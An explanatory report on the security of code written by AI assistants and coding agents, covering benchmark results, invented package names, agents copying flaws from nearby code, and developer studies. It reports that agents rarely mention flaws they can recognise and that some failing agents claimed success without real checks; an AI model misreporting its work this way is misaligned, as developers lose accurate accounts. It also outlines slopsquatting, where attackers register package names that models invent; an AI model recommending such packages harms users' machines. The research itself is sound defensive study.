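The problem also appears in larger generated programs. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) lists the scanner warnings that recur most often for each program feature. For file downloads, it lists only path injection, where a visitor's input determines which file the program opens.

One task in the study of 32 models was to unpack an archive, a file that contains other files. A file name in an archive can include "../", so code that doesn't check the path may write that file outside the intended folder. In C and C++, the models reproduced an example that had no path check. In Python, they called a ready-made function without turning on its filter. In Go, with no such example or function available, they mostly wrote their own check.

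## How often do current assistants suggest insecure code or packages?

The best-known figure dates from 2021. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early completion tool, 89 programming tasks in which a security mistake was easy to make. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

This figure applies only to risky tasks, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all AI-written code that is insecure. The researchers based their tasks on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, so every program could have a serious flaw. Much everyday code, such as a function that sorts a list of names, doesn't carry that risk. Nearly all later tests also use risky tasks, so their results don't apply to all AI-written code either.

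Researchers now mostly use one of two methods. Some ask a model for a short function and run static analysis on it, which is easy but doesn't check whether the code works. Others ask for a whole program or a new feature in a real project, then run the result and attack it. This takes more work because someone has to write each attack.

### Scanning short functions

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, runs the largest regular test of the first kind and has tested more than 150 models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test's 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Veracode checks the answer with its own scanner. The company is not a neutral judge, because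 it profits if customers think AI-written code needs scanning.

The first two weaknesses are SQL injection and outdated encryption. The third is cross-site scripting, where a program puts a visitor's text into a web page unchanged, so an attacker can submit a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. The fourth is log injection, where a program keeps the line breaks when it logs a visitor's message, so an attacker can send a message whose second line looks like a real log entry.

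According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate was 56%, compared with 55% in the company's first report. The rates for the four weaknesses were far apart:

| Weakness | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Outdated encryption methods | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

These figures aren't quite consistent. Each weakness has 20 tasks, so the overall average should be close to the average of the four rates, which is 49%. The report also gives an average of 56% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 51% for the rest. The average for all models can't be as high as the better group's. Veracode may have used different sets of models for different figures, but it doesn't explain the mismatch in its summary.

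Scores varied less between models than between types of weakness. GPT-5.5 led with 68%, although Veracode's spring update had put OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models at 70–72%. More than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding did no better than general ones, and size made little difference. Java scored lowest, at 29%, while the other three languages scored between 57% and 62%. Veracode suspects that models learned from too much old Java code, but it didn't test this.

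Veracode concludes that the security of generated code has barely improved in two years. Its choice of tasks makes that result more likely, because models do well on half of them and nearly always fail the other half. The average score will stay near the middle until models learn to prevent cross-site scripting or log injection.

Tests that run exploits against short functions show more progress. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three generations of models from seven developers. For every developer, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. The gap between the share of answers that worked and the share that also withstood the attack shrank from 30 percentage points for GPT-4o to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap of the newest flagships, at 28 points. Since 94% of its answers worked, about 30% of its working code was insecure.

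These tests confirm Veracode's finding on log injection, which nearly every model got wrong. The Python answers typically wrote the visitor's message straight into the log:

```
f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

The secure version needs only one more step, which removes the line breaks. Veracode's average for cross-site scripting was 15%, but the models' results varied widely. OpenAI's flagship model reduced its rate of insecure answers to zero, while the rate for Alibaba's Qwen models stayed at the maximum.

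Upgrading to a newer model can also make particular flaws more common. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined closely. In one task, a program had to search a text for whatever the user typed. Older flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that used a plain text search, but the newest ones wrote code that treated the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. An attacker can write a regular expression that keeps the program busy for a very long time.

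Some of the differences came from the programming languages' libraries (collections of ready-made code). Many websites give a logged-in user a signed token, and the program has to verify the signature with the right algorithm. The Python library won't read a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, and only 4% of the working Python answers were insecure, compared with 73% in Go. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after running 33 exploit tests on two agents' versions of the same web application. It found that the framework, the toolkit on which the application was built, explained most of the result.

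### Attacking whole programs

BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests models on writing a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The model has to write each of 28 applications in 14 toolkits, which makes 392 tasks. The benchmark runs ordinary tests and then attacks the program through the same web addresses a visitor would use. A program succeeds only if it passes every ordinary test and no attack works. The measured rate of secure programs is an upper limit because the attacks don't cover every flaw.

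Security experts wrote the BaxBench attacks by hand, which took about three hours per application, and the tasks may now be in models' training data. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to create new tasks and attacks instead. GPT-5 invents an application and writes the ordinary tests, then looks for likely flaws in several models' solutions and writes an attack for each flaw.

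A faulty attack could make secure programs look insecure. To guard against this, GPT-5 makes a second version of a solution by repairing or adding the flaw, without looking at the attack's code. The system keeps the attack only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the secure one. The researchers checked 71 of these attacks by hand and found that one was unsound.

The system produced 40 new applications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, wrote working programs about as often for these (83%) as for BaxBench (81%). But only 36% of its programs for the new applications were both working and secure, compared with 60% on BaxBench. For the ten hardest applications, which had about five web addresses each, 25% of its programs were both working and secure. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

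### Adding features to real projects

Most professional programming changes existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from past security repairs in open-source Python projects. For each task, they took the version of the project just before a repair, deleted the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to rewrite the feature from a description that didn't mention the flaw. The project's ordinary tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that came with the original repair check whether the old flaw is back. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions change an average of 175 lines.

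In one task from Django, a popular toolkit for websites, the agent has to write the function that checks a password. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet left out this calculation, so its function replied immediately for those accounts. The function worked, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist.

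Two similar benchmarks mainly test C and C++, languages in which a mistake with memory can crash a program or let an attacker take it over. SecRepoBench removes part of a real project and has the model fill it in. The model's code must pass the project's tests and not crash on an input that triggered the original flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the same task a developer had when they first introduced a vulnerability, starting from that point in the project's history. It checks the agent's code with ordinary tests, a known attack, and static analysis, which looks for new flaws that the attack would miss.

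The newest results come from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents and runs an extended version of SusVibes. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives these figures from September. Claude Code and Codex are agent programs, which give a model its tools and instructions.

| Model | Agent program | Working and secure | Working | Secure share of working code |
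|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 37.4% | 87.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 34.1% | 82.1% | 41.5% |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 32.4% | 73.7% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 20.1% | 67.6% | 29.7% |
| Fable 5.0 | Claude Code | 19.6% | 60.3% | 32.4% |

Progress in 2026 was fast. The best of the 21 combinations in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which runs to the end of May, had reached only 24%. But more than half of the working code in September contained the old flaw. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 only because more of its code worked. Its working code was secure slightly less often than Opus 5's.

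*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), from Endor Labs, describes a task that only Fable 5.1 solved securely. The program removes dangerous code from web pages. The old version cleaned the text first, then converted unusual characters to ordinary ones. An attacker could therefore write a script tag with the wide angle brackets used in East Asian text. The cleaning step left the tag in place, and the conversion turned it into a working script. Fable 5.1 rewrote the function, about 300 lines long, to convert the characters before cleaning the text.

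Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a human developer had written insecurely, so the original human code would score 0% on security. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents avoid mistakes that people are known to have made. Its results don't compare agents with human programmers in general, and they are weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes in ordinary work.

### What a reminder changes

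Asking a coding agent for secure code can help. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence to their request telling the agent to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities, the share of backends that were both working and secure rose substantially for all three agents they tested, which ran on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

More specific hints helped less in SusVibes, where the standard request already includes a general security reminder. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent with Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list, that share was 14.5%, but the share of all working solutions, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. The agent picked about seven types per task, although usually only one was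 relevant, and it often missed that one. The requests behind Endor Labs' September results also included a general reminder, so developers who don't mention security may get worse code than those figures suggest.

Reminders can break code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of the 28 BaxBench applications. Each entry below gives the number of secure programs out of those that worked. FastAPI and Flask are Python toolkits for web applications.

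| Run | No reminder | Security requirements supplied | Reminder written to match the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, FastAPI | 17 of 26 | 18 of 21 | 23 of 27 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 16 of 23 | 15 of 18 | 20 of 22 |
| Agent, Flask | 18 of 24 | 16 of 19 | 15 of 18 |

Over the three runs, the requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 70% to 84%. But the number of working programs fell from 73 to 58, so the number that were both working and secure fell slightly, from 51 to 49. The requirements still help a developer who tests the code and discards what doesn't work, because 9 of the remaining programs are insecure instead of 22. The reminder in the last column did better, with 58 working, secure programs, but a developer can't normally write one like it, because the people who wrote it knew which attacks would be used.

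*RealSec-bench* (2026) found a similar trade-off when five models wrote code for existing projects. Security instructions helped some models, but others produced working code less often.

### Why the headline rates differ

A single test run can yield several different rates. In Endor Labs' test of Fable 5.1, 156 solutions worked, and 67 of those were secure. The percentages imply 179 scored tasks, so 37% of tasks ended in working, secure code and 50% ended in working but insecure code. Of the working solutions, 57% were insecure. This last figure is the most useful to a developer about to accept code that passes its tests.

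Tests also differ in how they treat broken code. Veracode doesn't check whether a function works, so a broken function with no security flaw can count as a pass. BaxBench and SusVibes count it as a failure. A model that often writes broken code can therefore look better in a security scan than in a test that also requires the code to work.

The method used to check the code can affect the results even more. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an earlier study of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while researchers who read the same samples found it in 74%. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) had a similar problem when it tested seven older assistants on 81 Python tasks. CodeQL found no cases of six types of weakness, including SQL injection, so the researchers used GPT-4o to look for these, although it was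 also one of the models under test.

A program's result on BaxBench also depends partly on who wrote the attacks. When von Arx and colleagues ran their automatically written attacks on existing solutions from the benchmark, the new attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original attacks had. Some of the new attacks tried more variants, and others looked for additional weaknesses. But they also missed 164 insecure programs that the original attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored in plain text.

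Endor Labs excludes solutions that a model reproduces from its training data. The SusVibes projects are public, and some agents copy the original developers' comments word for word. Compagna reports that excluding these solutions lowers Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead. The exclusion makes sense for predicting how an agent will do on private code outside its training data. Endor Labs also drops tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess.

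The agent program also affects the score. Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% in Claude Code, but Endor Labs measured 29% for the same model in Cursor, another agent program. Differences between models' published scores may therefore reflect the agent programs rather than the models.

### Chatbots, forum answers and missing warnings

In *Just Another Copy and Paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared the security of code from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow. They asked ChatGPT Java security questions from Stack Overflow, then scanned 108 snippets from each source with CodeQL. The scanner reported 302 vulnerabilities in the Stack Overflow snippets and 248 in ChatGPT's.

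ChatGPT did somewhat better than the forum answers, but both averaged more than two reported flaws per snippet. The comparison relies on one scanner, CodeQL, which can miss many flaws. It also leaves out the text around forum code, including comments that may warn readers, though most of the insecure duplicates in the earlier study of Java answers had no warning. The 2024 version of ChatGPT is now old and forum answers have changed, so the difference today could be larger or smaller.

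An assistant could also help by pointing out flaws in the user's existing code. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three older models Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code but asked about something else. The models warned about the vulnerability in 12.6% to 40% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. Their warnings often explained the cause and the fix in more detail than Stack Overflow users had.

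Newer agents seldom warn about vulnerabilities in their own work. Sun and colleagues examined agents' final messages after they wrote vulnerable C or C++ code in projects that had similar flaws elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. But three of these agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases when the researchers asked whether the code contained any bugs. A developer who asks this question may therefore learn about a flaw that the agent would not have mentioned.

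### Packages that don't exist

Assistants also recommend packages, and sometimes they invent one. The Python tool for working with the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, used to have a command called `huggingface-cli`. To get it, a programmer had to install a package called `huggingface_hub`. Chatbots often suggested this instead:

```
pip install huggingface-cli
```

If a chatbot invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and the programmer looks for the right package. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. An attacker who notices that chatbots keep inventing the same name can publish a harmful package under it. The next person who follows the advice sees a normal installation, while the attacker's code runs on their machine. Some security researchers call this slopsquatting.

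In 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, tested the idea by registering `huggingface-cli` as an empty, harmless package. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and an Alibaba project included it in its installation instructions. Automated systems also download packages, so fewer people than that probably followed bad advice.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

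An attacker needs an invented package name that a model suggests repeatedly. To test how often this happens, the researchers reran 500 requests that had produced invented packages, ten times each. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Attackers can find the recurring names in the same way, by asking a popular model common questions and noting which packages don't exist.

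These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. Agents have also changed the risk because they can install packages themselves. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, so many invented names never reach the developer. But if an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no error and may install the package before anyone has read its name.

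### Packages that are out of date

A real package can be dangerous if the assistant suggests an old version. Models learn from text that stops at a certain date, and a popular version may appear in years of tutorials. For example, Log4j, a widely used Java package for writing logs, had a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. Researchers disclosed the flaw in December 2021 and the developers released a repaired version, but tutorials written before then still name vulnerable versions, and an assistant could repeat their advice.

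Endor Labs, which sells tools that check packages, reported in *State of Dependency Management 2025* that only one in five package versions recommended by coding assistants was safe, meaning that it existed and had no known vulnerability. A vulnerable version doesn't always make a program vulnerable, because the program may never use the affected part. The share of recommendations that an attacker could exploit is probably lower than four in five.

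Old package versions with known vulnerabilities are easier to catch than packages an assistant invented. A tool can compare a project's package list with public CVE records and report any match, whether a person or an assistant chose the version. A harmful package that someone registered yesterday under an invented name won't be in those records yet.

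## Why do coding agents repeat flaws in the code around them?

An assistant can learn an insecure pattern in training or copy one from the project it is working on. The chatbots that wrote vulnerable Node.js file servers probably learned the pattern in training, since they had no project to copy from. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) notes that training data often contain both the buggy and the repaired version of the same code, and that a model may learn the buggy one. A development team has little control over training data, but it can change its own repository, which a coding agent reads while it works.

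### Copying before there were agents

The 2021 Copilot study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, included a small experiment on whether Copilot copies flaws from the surrounding code. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from a subscription database. The researchers changed one thing at a time in the rest of the file and counted the suggestions that allowed SQL injection.

| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions |
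|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| A secure database function above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| A vulnerable database function above the gap | 17 of 18 |
| A comment asking for the code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |

This result comes from one task and an old model, but the difference between the two examples is too large to be chance. Asking the model for secure code didn't help.

A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation isn't always the best one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), about an early model that shares its name with today's Codex agent, predicted that the model would continue insecure code with more insecure code even if it could write something better. In the paper's test with ordinary bugs, the model wrote worse code after a subtly buggy example than it was capable of. The gap was wider for larger models,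 and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that buggy code in the training text is likely to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that imitates the text well will add bugs.

Later studies found the same weakness in other tools. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single potential bug in the existing code cut one early model's pass rate by more than half. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that Copilot and Cursor wrote more defective code even when the defective code already in the file had been disabled by turning it into a comment. Telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 22%.

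Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, studied next-edit suggestions, where an editor proposes the next change based on what the developer recently typed or viewed. In one test, the recent edits included an insecure SQL query, while the code at the cursor used safe queries. Four editors reproduced the insecure pattern in 55% of cases on average. In another test, the developer typed a password into the code and immediately undid it. The editors suggested putting it back in 90% of cases.

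The researchers built these cases to provoke failures and ran only ten per test in each editor, so the rates are rough. The editor Zed, for example, never copied the insecure query, although its underlying model, Zeta, did so in 33% of offline runs. The results help to separate flaws learned in training from flaws copied from nearby code. With no bad example in view, the editors used weak encryption less often than Zeta (57.5% against 90%), but they were no less likely than Zeta to copy a bad example when there was one.

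### The same task with different neighbours

In all these experiments, the researchers or the editor chose what the model saw, whereas an agent decides which files to open. To test whether agents also copy flaws, Sun and colleagues gave them identical tasks and changed only the security of related code elsewhere in the repository.

The score, like BaxBench's, is the share of an agent's outputs that both work and withstand the attacks. The effect of the surrounding code is the agent's score when related code is secure minus its score when related code is insecure.

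The more controlled experiment used 96 backend tasks, covering 24 web applications in each of four toolkits. The agent had to add a new application to a folder that already held up to five finished ones. The researchers prepared two versions of the folder, and in one they removed the finished applications' protections against flaws such as SQL injection and path traversal. The finished applications passed the same ordinary tests in both versions. The agent had no need to look at them, because the new application didn't depend on them and the request didn't mention them.

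Insecure neighbours lowered the score by an average of 3.4 points compared with a folder that had no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. These effects are small, since 3.4 points is about ten of the 288 programs each agent wrote in each condition. But all three agents lost points with insecure neighbours and gained points with secure ones, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

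The other experiment used real C and C++ projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and libxml2, which reads XML. Sun and colleagues took 20 places where developers had fixed a memory flaw, deleted the code, and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention the flaw. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check in one version and lacked it in the other. They then tested the rewritten code with an input known to crash the flawed program, to see whether the flaw had returned.

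All five agents did worse with insecure examples, by 25 to 49 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol fell furthest, from 91% to 42%. The researchers think the effect was larger than in the backend tasks because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job.

The 35.4-point gap includes both harm from bad examples and help from good ones, because a real project has no neutral version to compare with. In the backend experiment, good examples accounted for more than half of the 7.8-point gap. The tasks are also unusual, because the researchers needed flaws with similar code nearby. Only 253 of the 804 known flaws whose repair changed a single function had such code. The correctness test was lenient, since the project only had to compile.

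These projects are public, so the agents may have seen the original code in training. GLM 5.3 claimed to remember the code in 64% of its reasoning records, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it meant the version before or after the repair. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original in half of its runs but failed because it had no network access. Even if the agents had seen the original code, both still copied the flaws in front of them.

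### A missing check in smart-card software

One of the 20 tasks came from OpenSC, a project for working with smart cards. These cards store data in files, and each file has a path made up of bytes. The agent had to write code that copies the path of the parent folder and adds two bytes for the new file's number. OpenSC already had a nearly identical function for another type of card, MyEID. This is the secure version, simplified and with plainer names:

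```
path = parent_path;
if (path.length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2) {
    return ERROR;
}
path.bytes[path.length++] = file_number / 256;
path.bytes[path.length++] = file_number % 256;
```

The first line copies the parent's path, and the last two add the file number one byte at a time. The space reserved for a path has a fixed size, say 16 bytes. If the parent's path already fills it, the two new bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, because C doesn't stop a program from writing past the end. That can crash the program, and an attacker may be able to use it to change other data. The `if` prevents this by returning an error when there is too little room.

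In the insecure version of the repository, the MyEID function had no such check. GPT-5.6 Sol found the function, wrote that it followed the same pattern, and produced the same lines. The code compiled but crashed on the test input.

In the secure version, GPT-5.6 Sol found the same function and said it would copy the block "verbatim". It copied everything, including the check and the error message, and the attack failed. The agent's reasoning is encrypted, so nobody can tell whether it considered the length of the path in either run, and it may have simply copied the existing code both times.

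### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues repeated the C and C++ tasks with a sentence or two added to the request.

| Added instruction | Gap between secure and insecure examples |
|---|---|
| None | 25–49 points |
| Follow the repository's structure and code style | 39–55 points |
| Be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11–32 points |

Every agent lost more points to insecure surrounding code when it was asked to match the existing style. In the backend tasks, GLM 5.3's loss doubled from 4.5 to 9 points.

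The warning about existing code and the general security reminder both narrowed the gap between scores with secure and insecure examples, but neither closed it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% when the examples were secure and 68% when they weren't. The warning worked better for the two OpenAI models, and the reminder worked better for the other three.

In the backend tasks, agents warned about existing code benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. The warned agents seem to have relied less on all neighbouring code, whether or not it was secure.

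Longer guidance may not solve the problem either. *PRECEPT* (2026) gave Codex, running on the model Qwen3.6, libraries of security advice for SusVibes tasks. None made the code significantly more secure than no advice, although the experiment could detect only large differences. In about half of the 30 working but insecure solutions the researchers examined, the agent also needed to know how that project enforces security, for example through its permission rules. While the researchers were developing the library, the advice made up only 0.11% of the agent's input on these tasks, compared with 5.6% on a benchmark of simpler ones.

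### Which flaws spread

An agent might write insecure code because the project looks careless in general, or because the agent copies a particular pattern. In the first case, but not the second, an agent working in a project full of SQL injection flaws should also write more path traversal flaws.

Sun and colleagues found little sign that insecure surrounding code makes an agent's new code less secure in general. When the surrounding code's flaws were of types that didn't apply to the new application, the application's security changed only slightly and in no consistent direction, even when the request told the agent to follow the existing style. When the researchers gave the surrounding code just one type of flaw, the new code mostly had more flaws of that type. The increase was largest for poorly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting.

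This supports the explanation that agents copy flaws from the surrounding code rather than being generally careless, though only for backend tasks, where the effects were small. It also means a team can predict fairly well what an agent will get wrong. If a scan finds ten unprotected file downloads, the next file download an agent writes deserves a closer look.

### Agents that know better

Agents warned about the flaws they had copied in at most 11.8% of cases, but they often recognised them when Sun and colleagues asked about bugs. The three agents they questioned named the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, not counting general warnings or mentions of other bugs.

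In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it said it had followed another part of the project, and that part had a similar flaw. Explanations given afterwards, by an AI model or a person, aren't always the real reason, but the experiment supports these because changing the example changed the code.

So a lack of security knowledge explains only some of these failures. The agents apparently treated the existing code as a decision already made and didn't reconsider it until asked. A developer can ask the agent to reconsider the code, or have a separate AI system review it. But the 69.9% measures only recall, because the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable. It doesn't show how often the agents would report bugs in sound code.

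### Does the code get steadily worse?

Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle in which an agent copies a flaw, a later agent copies the copy, and the code base slowly becomes less secure. They suggest that the least careful contributor could set the standard for everyone else. They acknowledge that their experiments cover only one step of this cycle.

Other researchers have tracked code through repeated revisions. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) had models revise code ten times and found that vulnerabilities accumulated, with more appearing in later rounds. When the requests focused on security, 27% of the rounds made the code more secure, mostly early on. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) cites a 37.6% rise in vulnerabilities after five rounds of AI code generation. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) ran 288 chains of revisions and found some decline in security with all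 three models. Scanner warnings increased fastest when the requests asked for new features.

In these experiments, a model keeps reworking the same piece of code. The flaws may build up because the code becomes more complicated, without the model copying them from one part to another.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary development by having agents extend their own programs to meet a series of new requirements. In 77% of the runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions, and the code became more repetitive in about as many. These problems were less common and milder in the histories of 473 open-source projects. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but its quality declined just as fast. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a similar test, failing agents often reported success after checking their work only against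 their own expectations. Neither study measured security.

Some rough arithmetic shows how far the cycle could go. In the C and C++ tasks without extra instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time with secure examples and 58% with insecure ones. Count every failure as insecure code, and suppose that each new piece of code follows one existing piece chosen at random and that nobody repairs anything. If a share *s* of the existing code is insecure, the insecure share of new code is

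0.09 × (1 − *s*) + 0.58 × *s*

In a project where 5% of the code is insecure, 11.5% of new code would be insecure, so the insecure share would rise. In a project where 50% is insecure, 33.5% of new code would be insecure, so the share would fall. Both projects would drift towards about 18%, roughly twice the 9% that the agent would produce if it saw only secure examples. With the security reminder, the failure rates were 0% with secure examples and 32% with insecure ones, so the insecure share would shrink towards zero.

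The 18% is not a forecast, because agents don't choose examples at random and the 20 tasks were places where a flaw was likely. But the calculation shows that copying doesn't have to keep raising the insecure share of a code base indefinitely, since agents copy secure code too. The number of flaws still rises as long as some new code is insecure and nobody repairs the old code, even if the insecure share is falling.

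Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix known vulnerabilities before giving agents new work. Each repair removes a flaw and leaves a secure example for the next agent to copy.

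## Why do developers accept insecure suggestions?

Coding agents rarely mention the flaws in their own code, even those they can identify when asked. The developer therefore usually has the first chance to catch a flaw, when deciding, before any colleague sees the code, whether to keep it.

### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security-related tasks. Of the 47, 33 could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone had two hours and could search the web. The table shows how many wrote an answer with no security mistakes.

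| Task | With assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The folder task tested for path traversal. The assistant's code typically checked that the path began with `/safedir` without first resolving the `..`, so `/safedir/../etc/passwd` would pass the check. In the database task, the assistant often put the visitor's text directly into the query, as in the login example.

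On every task, the people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. In the folder task, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant much more (4.0 on the survey's scale) than those who wrote secure code (1.5), although only four people with the assistant wrote secure code for that task.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person shifts its results by seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and allowed for differences in training and experience, the effect of the assistant narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). The paper also gives inconsistent figures for SQL injection. In the text, 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote a vulnerable query, but the results table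 implies 21% for those without it, which would make the difference too small to rule out chance.

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little or no harm from a completion tool based on a smaller Codex model. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of them had the tool. The researchers tested whether the rate of severe mistakes per line was at most 10% higher among students with the tool than among the others. For code that compiled, the data supported that limit. The students with the tool averaged slightly fewer severe mistakes per line, although later papers sometimes misreport the 10% limit as a measured increase.

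The students with the tool typed about 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of their mistakes. The suggestions they accepted were therefore about as flawed as their own code. But suggestions spread one particular mistake, which can make a program use memory it has already released. For 17 of the 24 students who made this mistake, it first appeared in a suggestion. One student accepted ten suggestions containing it and left five copies in the finished program.

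The programming language probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. In Perry and colleagues' C task, the assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. The results for that task were mixed, much like those of Sandoval and colleagues.

The tasks also differed. In the Python tasks, security depended largely on which library or method the programmer chose, and the assistant often suggested insecure ones. Security in the shopping list task depended on many small memory checks, which students without the tool also forgot. Those students averaged about two severe mistakes per function, so the tool had less room to make the code worse.

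The students writing the shopping list also had more time, and their tool suggested only a few lines at once. Differences between the participants explain less, because most were students in both experiments. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered most. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes the results in this field as fragmented and dependent on how each study was designed.

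### Experiments with newer assistants

Both early experiments used models that are long out of date. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers, mostly freelancers and industry programmers. The researchers asked each developer to build part of a web application, including registration and login, with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The security of the code didn't differ significantly between the three groups. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

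In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), 44 professional developers each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other, which was harder, was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. The researchers told the developers that their code would be checked for security.

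On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers wrote working code with Copilot, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, nobody's connection code checked that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server.

Every solution failed this strict standard, so the experiment could not show much difference in security between the two conditions. Even so, in the Gmail task, the number of programs that worked but were insecure rose from 10 to 20 with Copilot. Broken programs are unlikely to reach customers, so an assistant can increase the amount of insecure code in use without making the typical program less secure.

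Most of these developers were confident in their code whether or not they had used Copilot. After each task, the researchers asked whether they had solved it securely, and only 11 of the 88 answers were a clear no. Three came after work with Copilot and eight after work without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore confirms that developers overestimate the security of their code, but it doesn't show that assistants make this worse.

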